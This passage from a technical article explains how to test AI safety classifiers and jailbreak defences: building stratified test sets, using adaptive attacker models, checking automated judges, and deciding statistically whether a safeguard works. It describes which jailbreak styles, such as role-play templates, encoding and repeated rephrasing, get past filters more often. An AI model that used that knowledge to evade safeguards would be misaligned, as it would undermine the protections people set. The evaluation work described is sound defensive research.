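An average over all traffic can hide a group of users who receive most of the false positives. Suppose 1% of harmless exchanges concern chemistry, and a classifier wrongly flags 3% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The overall rate is again about 0.05%, but harmless chemistry exchanges are flagged 150 times as often as other harmless exchanges. These numbers are invented, but the pattern has some support. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues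 found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### What live traffic cannot show

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real exchanges without affecting the answers. This is better evidence about refusals than any test set, but it is almost no evidence about attacks. The share of traffic flagged is πr + (1 − π)f, where π is the share of exchanges that are attacks, r is the share of attacks flagged, and f is the share of harmless exchanges flagged. All three are unknown, and one measurement can't determine them. A flag rate of 0.05% could mean that there were no attacks and every flag was wrong, or that 0.1% of exchanges were attacks and the classifier caught half of them with no false flags.

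Reviewers can read the flagged exchanges to find out how many flags are correct, but to find missed attacks they have to read exchanges that the classifier passed. If they read 10,000 of these at random and found no attacks, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of missed attacks at 0.03%. Ten million exchanges could then still contain up to about 3,000 missed attacks, compared with 5,000 flags. Sampling more heavily from exchanges that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared should find mistakes faster, but it would miss any attack that the probe scored as harmless. Reviewers may also fail to recognise an attack that hides its meaning well enough to get past both stages.

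A flag can also be correct without preventing harm, because the protected model might have refused anyway or given a useless answer. In the test with the prototype's attack prompts, the model without classifiers gave a harmful answer only about 14% of the time, so most of the flags on those prompts could not have prevented one. In a shadow deployment, the model still answers, so reviewers can check what a flag would have stopped.

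It can't show what people would do after a refusal. Some attackers would give up, and others would rephrase the request until it got through, as in the adaptive attacks on filters described earlier. Once the classifier starts blocking, the traffic changes, and fewer flags could mean either that attackers have left or that they have learned to avoid detection.

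## How to build a varied test set

Live traffic provides little evidence about missed attacks, so that evidence has to come from a test set. The nine steps below use one invented example. A company has a coding assistant that people use in a chat window or as an agent that edits files and runs commands. A probe screens for requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company wants to know whether a new probe is better than the current one.

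MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, provides the most detailed recent example to follow for several of the steps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium tested eight open-weight models, first with 264 plain harmful requests and then with the same requests disguised by known jailbreaks. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

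### 1. State the claim

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying in advance what counts as a successful attack, which harmful goals the attackers have, and what the attackers can do. Without these, nobody can tell whether an item belongs in the test. For example, an earlier study reported attack success above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts behind that figure and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

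The company could claim that the new probe misses fewer requests for usable help with a cyberattack than the current probe when each is set to flag 0.1% of ordinary traffic, even if the sender can try 50 times. This claim covers users who see only the assistant's replies. It leaves out prompt injection, which would need its own test set.

### 2. Cross the features in a grid

Next, the team lists the features that may change the probe's effect and then lists every combination of them, because a probe can work on long inputs and on encoded inputs but fail on inputs that are both. Two interfaces, two lengths, one or several turns, and four ways of phrasing the request give 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations, or cells. Half of these can't occur in this product, because the chat window rejects long text and every agent session takes several turns. The team should keep cells that are possible but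 rare in its logs, since an attacker can choose them on purpose.

The table shows the 16 remaining cells, with the number of harmful and harmless items in each.

| Setting | Plain request | Presented as professional work | Role-play or template | Encoded or translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat message | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 |
| Chat over several turns | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 |
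| Short agent session | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 |
| Long agent session | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 | 64 + 64 |

If a cell has 64 independent harmful items and a probe misses none of them, its true miss rate for that cell is below 5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If it misses half, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Using the same number of items in every cell makes the cells about equally informative, but it doesn't reflect how common each kind of request is, so any overall figure needs to be weighted by those frequencies.

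MLCommons crosses 11 kinds of harm with a jailbreak taxonomy of eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism, so one can count what the benchmark covers. Both dimensions matter because the rate of unsafe answers varied with the type of attack and the kind of harm. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small changes to the text. Violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe answers to plain requests, 1.56%, but the largest rise under attack, to 16.67%. For sexual content, the rate fell under attack, from 20.31% to 17.67%.

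### 3. Draw items from independent sources

Items from the same source tend to share a style and subject matter, so a team that uses only one source can't tell whether a result depends on those shared features. The company uses four sources: its own security staff, outside testers, public datasets, and harmful requests that reviewers found in real traffic, with identifying details removed. Each source supplies 16 requests on each of four topics (malicious software, breaking into systems, stealing credentials and disrupting services), for a total of 256. If one source supplied all the requests about stealing credentials, the team couldn't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the source.

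The team then writes four versions of every request, one for each setting and each in a different form. It rotates the forms so that each cell gets exactly 64 requests, four from every combination of topic and source, for a total of 1,024 harmful items.

To measure false alarms, the team also draws 20,000 exchanges at random from ordinary traffic. Reviewers need to read only the flagged ones, because nearly all the others are harmless. If they find 20 false alarms, the measured rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.15%.

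MLCommons took all its prompts from one public set of about 12,000. It ran them on 12 models and kept only those that at least two answered unsafely. For each kind of harm, it then shortlisted the 75 prompts that the most models had answered safely, and two reviewers chose 24 of them. The reviewers preferred short, direct prompts because these are easy to disguise. That makes sense for a jailbreak benchmark, but the prompts are more alike than real requests would be, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are not a random sample of each harm.

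### 4. Group near-duplicates and count the groups

Suppose the team first collects 700 candidate requests. Software flags likely near-duplicates, by meaning and by shared text, and people check them. The team takes at most one request from each group of near-duplicates. It also has to compare the test requests with the probe's training data, since a near-copy there would make the test too easy.

All versions of a request count as one group, so the 1,024 harmful items form 256 groups. If outcomes for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the items carry as much information about the average as 465 independent ones. Writing only 64 requests and putting each in all 16 cells would have saved the team effort and still produced 1,024 items, but the design effect would be 7 and the effective sample size only 146. Some reuse is still helpful,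 because comparing two cells is more precise when they share requests.

MLCommons has 24 requests for each kind of harm. If it applied all 11 of the attacks it reports to each request, it had 264 attack prompts per kind of harm. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of a request, these would provide only as much information as 44 independent prompts. The figures for plain requests rest on even less data. Eight models each answered 24 requests about violent crime, so the 1.56% unsafe rate represents three unsafe answers out of 192. The small number of requests is one reason MLCommons doesn't publish each model's results by kind of harm.

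### 5. Pair each harmful item with a harmless one

A detector can do well on a test by recognising the form of the harmful items, unless the test also has harmless items in the same form. Fomin traced at least 11 of the 14 shortcut features in the Llama-3.1-8B probe to datasets that contain only harmful prompts. Pairing harmful items with harmless ones of the same form removes the easiest shortcuts, but on datasets with a real mix of harmful and harmless prompts, Fomin still found a 12.5-point performance gap between familiar and held-out data.

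For each harmful item, the company's team writes a harmless one that keeps the setting, form, length and as much of the vocabulary as possible. For example, a request to break into someone else's server becomes a request to secure one's own. A language model can make the change, much as in the cleaned-prompt experiment on probes, but a person has to check that the new request is harmless.

Harmless counterparts would also have helped MLCommons explain why three of the eight models it tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The models may have been robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The automated judge may also have made errors. If a model also refused harmless requests in the same disguises, that would suggest it was reacting to the disguise itself, but the benchmark has only harmful requests.

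### 6. Hold out whole kinds of input

The team now decides which kinds of input to exclude from the data used to train the probe and set its threshold. It holds out long agent sessions, encoded or translated requests, requests about disrupting services, and everything from the outside testers. None of the test requests appear in training, but 324 of the 1,024 harmful items are of a familiar kind in all four respects. The other 700 are new in at least one respect, but only four of them are new in every respect, so the team would have to write more if its claim depended on such cases.

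The choice of what to hold out can greatly change the result. In Fomin's study, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of one held-out set of attacks on agents, while the probe for a small Qwen model caught none. The team should therefore repeat the test with different topics, sources and forms held out. Each repetition requires retraining, which takes minutes for a simple linear probe but could take too much compute for a large classifier.

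Models that help to build the attacks should also be kept out of the test. MLCommons excludes them because attacks tuned on a model are likely to work unusually well against it. However, it discovered afterwards that one of the eight models it tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped to generate one attack and choose the settings of others. Maple and colleagues kept the model in the results and warned that it may look more vulnerable than it is.

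### 7. Keep some items private and replace them regularly

Developers can train on public test items, deliberately or by accident, which raises the score without any general improvement. MLCommons publishes its taxonomy, its scoring rules and the error rates of its automated judge. It keeps the attacks, the disguised prompts and the judge's instructions private, although authorised reviewers can inspect them. It also limited this version of its benchmark to open-weight models, partly so that it could control who kept copies of the prompts.

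The company could publish 64 of its 256 requests and keep the rest private. It should publish all versions of a request or none, because one version reveals most of the others. Every six months it could replace 64 of the private requests after running the old and new ones on the same probes.

Without that overlap, scores from different versions of a test aren't comparable. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 points in version 1.0. But the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so Maple and colleagues rightly don't treat the smaller rise as evidence that models became safer.

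### 8. Add an adaptive search

A fixed test set can't show what an attacker might learn by trying repeatedly. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios, such as trying to get an assistant to reveal a password. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt, depending on the defending model, and 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 attempts. The rate was still rising when the attempts ran out. Learning mattered as well as persistence, since in three of the scenarios attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when they could see their earlier attempts and in none of 36 when they couldn't.

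The team has to search for attacks against each probe separately. Testing the new probe on attacks that got past the current one favours the new probe even if the two are equally good, though it takes less work. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks, which worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model and 11.8% of the time on the other two. A developer who collected successful attacks and then changed nothing could therefore see the success rate fall from 100% to about 67%, although part of that drop may come from the replays' stricter definition of success.

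In the company's test, two attacker models and a group of human testers each try to get past every probe on 64 of the requests, with up to 50 attempts per request. An attempt succeeds if the probe doesn't flag it and the assistant gives usable help. The team records the share of requests with at least one success after 1, 5, 15 and 50 attempts, and adds the successful attacks to the next version of the private set.

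The search should cover several kinds of situation. Jain and colleagues also tested a paragraph instructing the defending model to trust its main task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the two scenarios with fake authority, they fell from 23 to 0 out of 90, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 out of 45. A test set with only the fake-authority scenarios would have greatly overstated the paragraph's general benefit, and one with only the password scenario would have shown no benefit.

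### 9. Check the judge and the counting rule

On the fixed items, the team can compare each probe's flags with the labels. In the adaptive search, something also has to judge whether the assistant's answer was harmful. If α is the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of these that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful, the measured success rate is on average

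*s*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems appear different. In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the first system, and *s* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second. If the two systems were the same model before and after an intervention, the judge's errors would create a false improvement of 14 percentage points.

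MLCommons checked its judge, which combines several language models, against human labels. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, even a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because more of the benchmark's answers were plain refusals. An error rate measured on one mix of answers may not apply to another, so the team needs human labels in every stratum.

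The human labels have weaknesses too. The 859 labelled answers came from only 15 requests. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of the answers, and one person labelled the rest. The nine reviewers' agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, but it was lower on the two ratings behind the verdict, at only 0.54 on whether the answer treats the harm as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it helps someone cause the harm.

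The choice of judge also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The first set included refusals, but the second had none, so its 330 answers were harder to classify.

| Judge | F1, with refusals | F1, without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.5 | 89.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 89.8 | 85.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 81.2 | 69.6 |

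JADES splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses them. It did best on both datasets. Its developers created the first, which might have given it an advantage there, but the second came from the developers of another judge.

A judge's total can be nearly right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. On the second set, Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge marked 85 attacks as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 that did succeed. The two kinds of error mostly cancelled out, so the measured success rate of 26% was close to the true rate of 22%. They may not cancel in every cell, or to the same extent before and after an intervention.

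The rule for counting attempts can matter as much as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which one attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first attack had 392 attempts per request and the second had one, so the two rates aren't comparable. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing how many attempts each one had and how it used them. The success rate of a rewriting attack fell from 64% to 16%, while that of an attack based on fiction rose from 32% to 66%.

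Plain requests also succeed more often with more attempts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent undisguised harmful requests to six models. The average success rate was 22.67% with five attempts per request and 36.83% with 80. Nearly half of that rise came from Vicuna, which went from 58% to 98%, while GPT-4o went only from 7% to 11%. The company should therefore give both probes the same number of attempts and include repeated plain requests as a baseline.

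To check its judge, the team has people label 32 answers per cell for each probe, 16 that the judge called harmful and 16 that it called safe, where enough exist. This will expose only large errors, because even if people agree with the judge on all 16 answers of one type in a cell, its true error rate on such answers could be as high as 17%.

### Whether a smaller test would do

A test like this is expensive, mostly because of writing and labelling. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their item response models to make tests much shorter. On several benchmarks, they could estimate scores from about ten items, chosen one at a time according to the tested model's earlier answers, which cut the number of items by 97% to 99%. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. They also built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each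 ability in their factor analysis, and all three did better than random subsets of the same size. The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks quickly as tests grow. With 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

The main risk is that these methods choose items that separated past models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which every model had the same result. Such items can't help rank those models, but a new kind of failure would first show up on items that every past model passed. They tested their selections on randomly held-out models, which were mostly similar to those used to choose the items, and they acknowledge that the items may not stay informative for future models.

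Capability tests provide evidence of this problem. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), researchers chose questions using weaker models, then used them to predict the scores of the strongest 30% of models. A random 10% of the questions predicted those scores better than all but one of the selection methods, and its margin of error overlapped with that of the exception. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem when choosing whole benchmarks instead of single questions. On HELM Lite, a suite of language-model tests, every selection method predicted new models' scores less accurately than those of randomly chosen models.

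Short tests are still useful for frequent checks during development. The company could run 160 items every day, ten chosen at random from each cell, and use the full set before making a claim. Random selection is somewhat less precise for familiar models, but it doesn't depend on the next probe failing where earlier ones did.

### Artificial variety, wrong labels and missing cells

Language models can write thousands of test items cheaply, but items from one model may differ in topic and still share a style. Using several models doesn't guarantee variety either. Jain and colleagues report that their three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But they also had three times as many trials, and no two successful inputs were identical. With that many trials and the same success rate, the best attacker would probably have found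 about three times as many as it did. Counting the scenarios or cells each attacker can break would measure variety better than counting different texts.

The company can limit the problem by having people write some of the versions in every cell and by using the same models for harmful and harmless items, so that a model's style doesn't reveal the label. It can then compare the probes separately on human-written and machine-written items. If the new probe is better only on the machine-written ones, the gain may not carry over to real users. Fomin also suggests using the dataset classifier described earlier to check how recognisable each source is. A held-out dataset is a weak test if it was created with the same methods as the training data.

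Wrong labels limit how small a difference the test can measure. If 5% of the items labelled harmful are harmless, a perfect probe will appear to miss 5% of attacks, and a worse probe that flags those items will look better. Many cybersecurity requests are easy to mislabel because the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on whether the sender has permission. Three security specialists should independently label each of the 256 harmful requests and their 256 harmless counterparts. The team should report disputed requests separately rather than delete them, because deleting them would make the test easier than real use.

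No grid can cover everything. MLCommons implemented at least one attack in each of its eight categories but had to leave one category out of the results because of a problem with the judge. It also says the benchmark doesn't cover multi-turn conversations, images or agents. Results on held-out kinds of input show roughly how much worse a probe will do on future attacks, but only if those attacks are about as unfamiliar as the held-out inputs. The company should also publish the list of cells it dropped, because if it later allows long text in the chat window, eight of them will become possible and the old results won't cover them.

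## How to decide from a varied test set whether an intervention works

A varied test set gives a separate result for each kind of input, and these results often conflict. Suppose a company tests a new safeguard on six kinds of input, with 180 harmful prompts of each kind, and measures how much the share of harmful answers falls.

| Stratum | Reduction in failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct requests | 30 |
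| Role-play | 28 |
| Translated requests | 25 |
| Long documents | 4 |
| Conversations over several turns | 0 |
| Agent tasks | −3 |

Each figure has a standard error of 4 points, so its 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. The average reduction is 14 points. These numbers are invented, but many of the real interventions described earlier also helped a lot on some inputs and hardly at all on others.

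### Comparing the same prompts with and without the safeguard

The company should run the same prompts through the system with and without the safeguard, then give each prompt a difference d of 1 if the safeguard prevented a failure, −1 if it caused one and 0 if nothing changed. The standard error of the average difference is √(Var(d)/n), where n is the number of prompts.

Suppose 90 of the 180 direct requests fail without the safeguard and 36 fail with it, because 60 prompts stopped failing and 6 started failing. The failure rate falls by 54/180, or 30 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.9 points. If the company had used a different set of 180 prompts for each version, the standard error would have been 4.8 points, and reducing it to 3.9 would have taken about 267 prompts per version. Pairing also lets the company identify the six new failures, which someone should read.

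If some prompts are variants of one another, the company should calculate the standard error from clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the formula

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ],

where d_ic is the difference for prompt i in cluster c and d̄ is the average difference. When variants of a request change together, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On real results from two reading tests with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for one test and 1.10 times for the other. If the same request appears in several strata, all its versions belong in one cluster when the company calculates the error of the overall average.

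Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces the noise from the model's own randomness. In one example from the same paper, going from one answer per question to ten on 198 questions lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to about 7.5. But ten answers to one prompt don't count as ten prompts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each prompt. Readers can't tell what share of the answers was harmful, although that share is what users would experience.

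### Three intervals around one average

A standard error of 4 points in each stratum can't explain results that range from −3 to 30, so the safeguard's true effect differs between strata. If it were the same in all six, the standard error of the average would be 4/√6 = 1.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 11 to 17.

A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary. The true effect in stratum s, dₛ, comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the measured effect adds sampling error to it:

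dₛ ~ N(μ, τ²), measured effect ~ N(dₛ, SEₛ²).

The six measured effects have a variance of 231.6. Sampling error accounts for about 4² = 16 of this, which leaves a between-stratum variance, τ², of 215.6. The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is therefore about 14.7 points. The standard error of the average becomes √(231.6/6) = 6.2, and the interval widens to about 2 to 26 points.

That interval still describes an average. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a prediction interval for the true effect in a single new setting. It is

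M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²),

where M is the average and t comes from the t-distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are strata. With six strata, t is 2.78 and the interval is 14 ± 44, or about −30 to 58.

| Interval | Range | What the company can say |
|---|---|---|
| Constant effect | 11 to 17 | Failures fell by 11 to 17 points on average across these six kinds of input |
| Varying effect | 2 to 26 | The average reduction across comparable kinds of input is probably between 2 and 26 points |
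| Prediction for a new stratum | −30 to 58 | On one new kind of input, the safeguard could help greatly, do nothing or make things worse |

The narrowest interval is valid if the company uses it only for the equally weighted average of the six strata it tested. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook on reviewing medical evidence, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) note that such an average is meaningful even if the effects differ. The interval becomes misleading when the company uses it to describe other kinds of input.

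*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

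Medical researchers often confuse the intervals too. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, checked 44 reviews that used a random-effects model, and none correctly described the result as an average effect. In one of their examples, covering 12 trials, hospital rehabilitation raised older patients' odds of functional improvement by 36% on average, with a confidence interval from 7% to 71%. The prediction interval ran from a 30% decrease to a 164% increase, so the treatment might not help in a particular setting.

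A prediction interval alone doesn't show how likely harm is. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing thresholds for a worthwhile benefit and a serious harm, then calculating the share of comparable settings where the effect would pass each threshold. In the company's example, with both thresholds set at 5 points, the safeguard would bring a worthwhile benefit in about 70% of comparable new strata, serious harm in about 14%, and little difference in the rest.

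### How little six strata reveal about the variance

Those percentages look more precise than they are. A standard method puts τ anywhere from about 9 to 37 points, and the interval of 2 to 26 ignores this uncertainty. The Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which Deeks and colleagues describe as better in most cases like this one, widens that interval to about −2 to 30, so the company can't be confident that the average effect on comparable inputs is positive. The prediction interval also depends on a convention about degrees of freedom. Siemens and colleagues follow newer advice to use one more, which would change the prediction interval to −27 to 55.

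The assumption of a normal distribution is also doubtful. Three strata have reductions near 28 points, three have reductions near zero, and none is close to the average of 14. Six results are too few to show that there are two separate groups, but the company should look for a cause of the difference before assuming a normal distribution. The strata with little benefit all involve long inputs or several steps, so a sensible next experiment would vary input length alone.

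Some of the variation may come from measuring reductions in percentage points. In the earlier example, the intervention halved every failure rate, so the ratio was always the same, but the reductions were 2 and 30 points. Deeks and colleagues report that ratios usually vary less between medical studies than absolute differences do, so the company should calculate both. Ratios would also avoid impossible predictions, such as a 58-point reduction where only 45% of prompts failed without the intervention.

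A prediction interval also applies only to new strata that can be treated as draws from the same distribution as the tested ones. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025) calls this exchangeability. An attacker searches for the input on which the safeguard works worst rather than drawing one at random, so the true effect there could easily fall outside the interval.

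### The older argument about generalising across stimuli

An experimenter who shows many people the same few words or photographs can learn a lot about those items but little about others. Psychologists have argued about this problem since at least the 1960s. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the criticism to language models and traces its best-known form to a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark, who called the error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The usual remedy is a mixed model, which treats the items as a sample from a larger population. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends this approach for experiments with people and items.

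*Beyond statistical significance* (2025) finds that in multilingual tests of language models, ignoring the variation between languages can make differences between models look more significant than they are. A mixed model can include prompts, clusters and strata at once, but it needs more assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing its results with those from the clustered formula, because a simple mixed model uses one variance for all clusters even if some are far more repetitive than others.

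*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn et al., 2025) argues that this tradition has put too much effort into calculating the average, and recommends choosing a few items carefully and plotting the result for each one. In one study it reanalyses, people chose Black partners for a task 23% of the time when the partners were in one pose and 22% in the other, and the researchers concluded that pose had no effect. For individual photographs, pose raised or lowered the rate by 12.7 percentage points on average, and about half of these differences were statistically significant, but the increases and decreases cancelled out in the overall average.

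These approaches conflict less than they seem to. The company needs a model of the variation to make a claim about new inputs, and the results for each stratum to find out why the safeguard works on some inputs and not others. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) adds that too few stimuli can also mislead researchers about what they are measuring. Shortcuts in safety filters are an example of this problem.

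### Choosing between an average, the worst stratum and a harm-weighted average

When users run into failures by accident, the natural summary is an average weighted by expected use. Equal weights would be wrong for most products. If agent tasks made up 70% of the company's traffic and the other five strata 6% each, the average reduction would fall from 14 points to 3.

To protect against adversaries, the company needs to know the failure rate in the weakest stratum, because attackers can choose where to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues more generally that a good average score doesn't show how well a defence works on the inputs that are easiest to attack. But the stratum with the smallest improvement isn't always the weakest. The same six reductions could come from either of these sets of failure rates.

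| Stratum | Case A, before and after | Case B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 45% → 15% | 70% → 40% |
| Role-play | 45% → 17% | 68% → 40% |
| Translated requests | 45% → 20% | 65% → 40% |
| Long documents | 45% → 41% | 30% → 26% |
| Conversations | 45% → 45% | 25% → 25% |
| Agent tasks | 45% → 48% | 20% → 23% |

In case A, an attacker who always picks the weakest stratum succeeds 45% of the time before the change and 48% after it. In case B, the same attacker's success rate falls from 70% to 40%. Reporting only the reductions would hide this difference, so the company should also report the failure rates.

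In a harm-weighted average, each stratum's weight is its frequency times the damage a failure there would do. If the six strata are equally common but a failure in an agent task does ten times as much damage as any other, the weighted reduction is 3.8 points instead of 14. If agent failures are more than 29 times as damaging, the weighted reduction is negative. A negative result would be weak evidence that the safeguard does harm, because it would depend mostly on the agent-task estimate, which is −3 points with a standard error of 4.

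This kind of average can suit rare catastrophic misuse, but only if the weights reflect how much worse a catastrophe is. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) gives harmful answers a weight of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. On that scale, three minor failures count as much as one severe failure, which would make little sense for misuse involving weapons. A severity scale can still reveal failures that a pass-or-fail score hides. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a tool filter reduced the attack success rate to zero, but one agent run, 2% of the total, still caused serious harm by another route.

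When people disagree about the weights, the company can calculate the result under every set that seems reasonable. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) recommends this for medical trials, along with fixing the acceptable rules beforehand and reporting both the smallest benefit and the individual results. In one HIV trial, the treatment looked better when the analysis ranked one type of immune cell first and worse when it ranked another first, so the trial didn't support a claim of benefit under every acceptable rule.

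Rare catastrophic misuse is also harder to measure, because a test may produce no failures with or without the safeguard. The measured reduction is then zero whatever the weight, so the company has to use an upper limit on the failure rate instead and decide how low it must be. Kaur derives the required evidence from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should release the system only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that requires the hundredfold shift in the earlier table of sample sizes. No prompt set of practical size can provide that shift for very rare harms, so the company needs other evidence, such as the results of skilled attacks.

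### Many strata and a fixed budget

Testing more strata produces more chance findings. If a safeguard has no effect anywhere, six independent strata tested at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of showing at least one significant change, and 16 strata have a 56% chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of strata keeps this chance at or below 5%, and the company's three large reductions would easily pass that stricter test.

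It is also a mistake, as Deeks and colleagues warn, to conclude that two strata differ because only one result is significant. For example, if the reductions were 9 and 6 points, each with a standard error of 4, only the first would be significant. But the difference between them would be only 3 points, with a standard error of 5.7.

Splitting a fixed number of prompts across more strata makes each stratum's result less precise but gives a better estimate of the average over comparable inputs. The table shows four ways to divide the same 1,080 prompts, assuming τ stays at 14.7. The prediction intervals use the newer convention.

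| Design | Standard error in each stratum | Standard error of the average over comparable strata | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stratum of 1,080 | 1.6 | Can't be estimated | Can't be calculated |
| 6 strata of 180 | 4.0 | 6.2 | ± 41 |
| 12 strata of 90 | 5.7 | 4.5 | ± 34 |
| 24 strata of 45 | 8.0 | 3.4 | ± 31 |

Testing a single stratum seems to give the most precise answer because it can't measure variation between strata. With 24 strata, the company would know the average much better but could easily miss a 15-point harm in one of them. The prediction interval stays wide in every design because more data doesn't make the safeguard's effect more consistent. A company that worries mostly about one dangerous stratum should give that stratum more prompts and accept less precision elsewhere.

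### A decision rule fixed in advance

The company should write down the strata, weights, thresholds and permitted claims before it sees any results. Otherwise, it can choose the summary that makes the safeguard look best. The thresholds below are illustrative. Suppose the company trained and tuned the safeguard on the first three kinds of input and held out the other three.

| Requirement | Threshold | Result |
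|---|---|---|
| Minimum benefit | 95% interval for the six-stratum average entirely above 5 points | 11 to 17: passes |
| Maximum harm | In every stratum, 95% confidence that failures rise by less than 10 points | At most 9.6 in the worst stratum: passes |
| Over-refusal | 95% confidence that refusals of harmless prompts rise by less than 2 points | At most 1.2: passes |
| Held-out performance | Average reduction of at least 5 points on the held-out strata | 0.3: fails |

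The company can say that failures fell by 25 to 30 points on direct, role-play and translated requests, and that it found no clear change on the other three kinds. It shouldn't say that the safeguard has no effect on those three, since the result for long documents is compatible with a reduction of up to 12 points. It also can't claim that the safeguard reduces failures in general. The company may still install the safeguard, which helps with three kinds of request and stayed within the limits on harm and over-refusal.

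The maximum-harm requirement needs more data than it might seem to. Every stratum has to pass, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary, but a safeguard with no effect in any stratum would pass in all six only about 27% of the time. Doubling the number of prompts would raise that to about 84%. If the company can't run more prompts, it should choose a looser harm limit before the test, not after a stratum fails.

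A study can also set rules for how it words its conclusions, as a November 2026 paper on emotion recognition did. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues) treated differences of less than two points as negligible and labelled results as holding either "on our datasets" or as "generalisable to new datasets". The best systems without task-specific training scored 8 to 15 points higher than two kinds of model trained on other datasets, but only one of those advantages was labelled generalisable. The same systems scored about one point lower on average than models trained on the target dataset. Piccolo and colleagues didn't call this a tie, because their data couldn't rule out a gap of 4 to 5 points. They acknowledge that they wrote their plan after seeing the average scores, so it offers less protection than a plan made beforehand.

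Kaur recommends publishing the plan, the exact numbers of failures and trials, the unit of counting and the correlation within clusters. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm rate.

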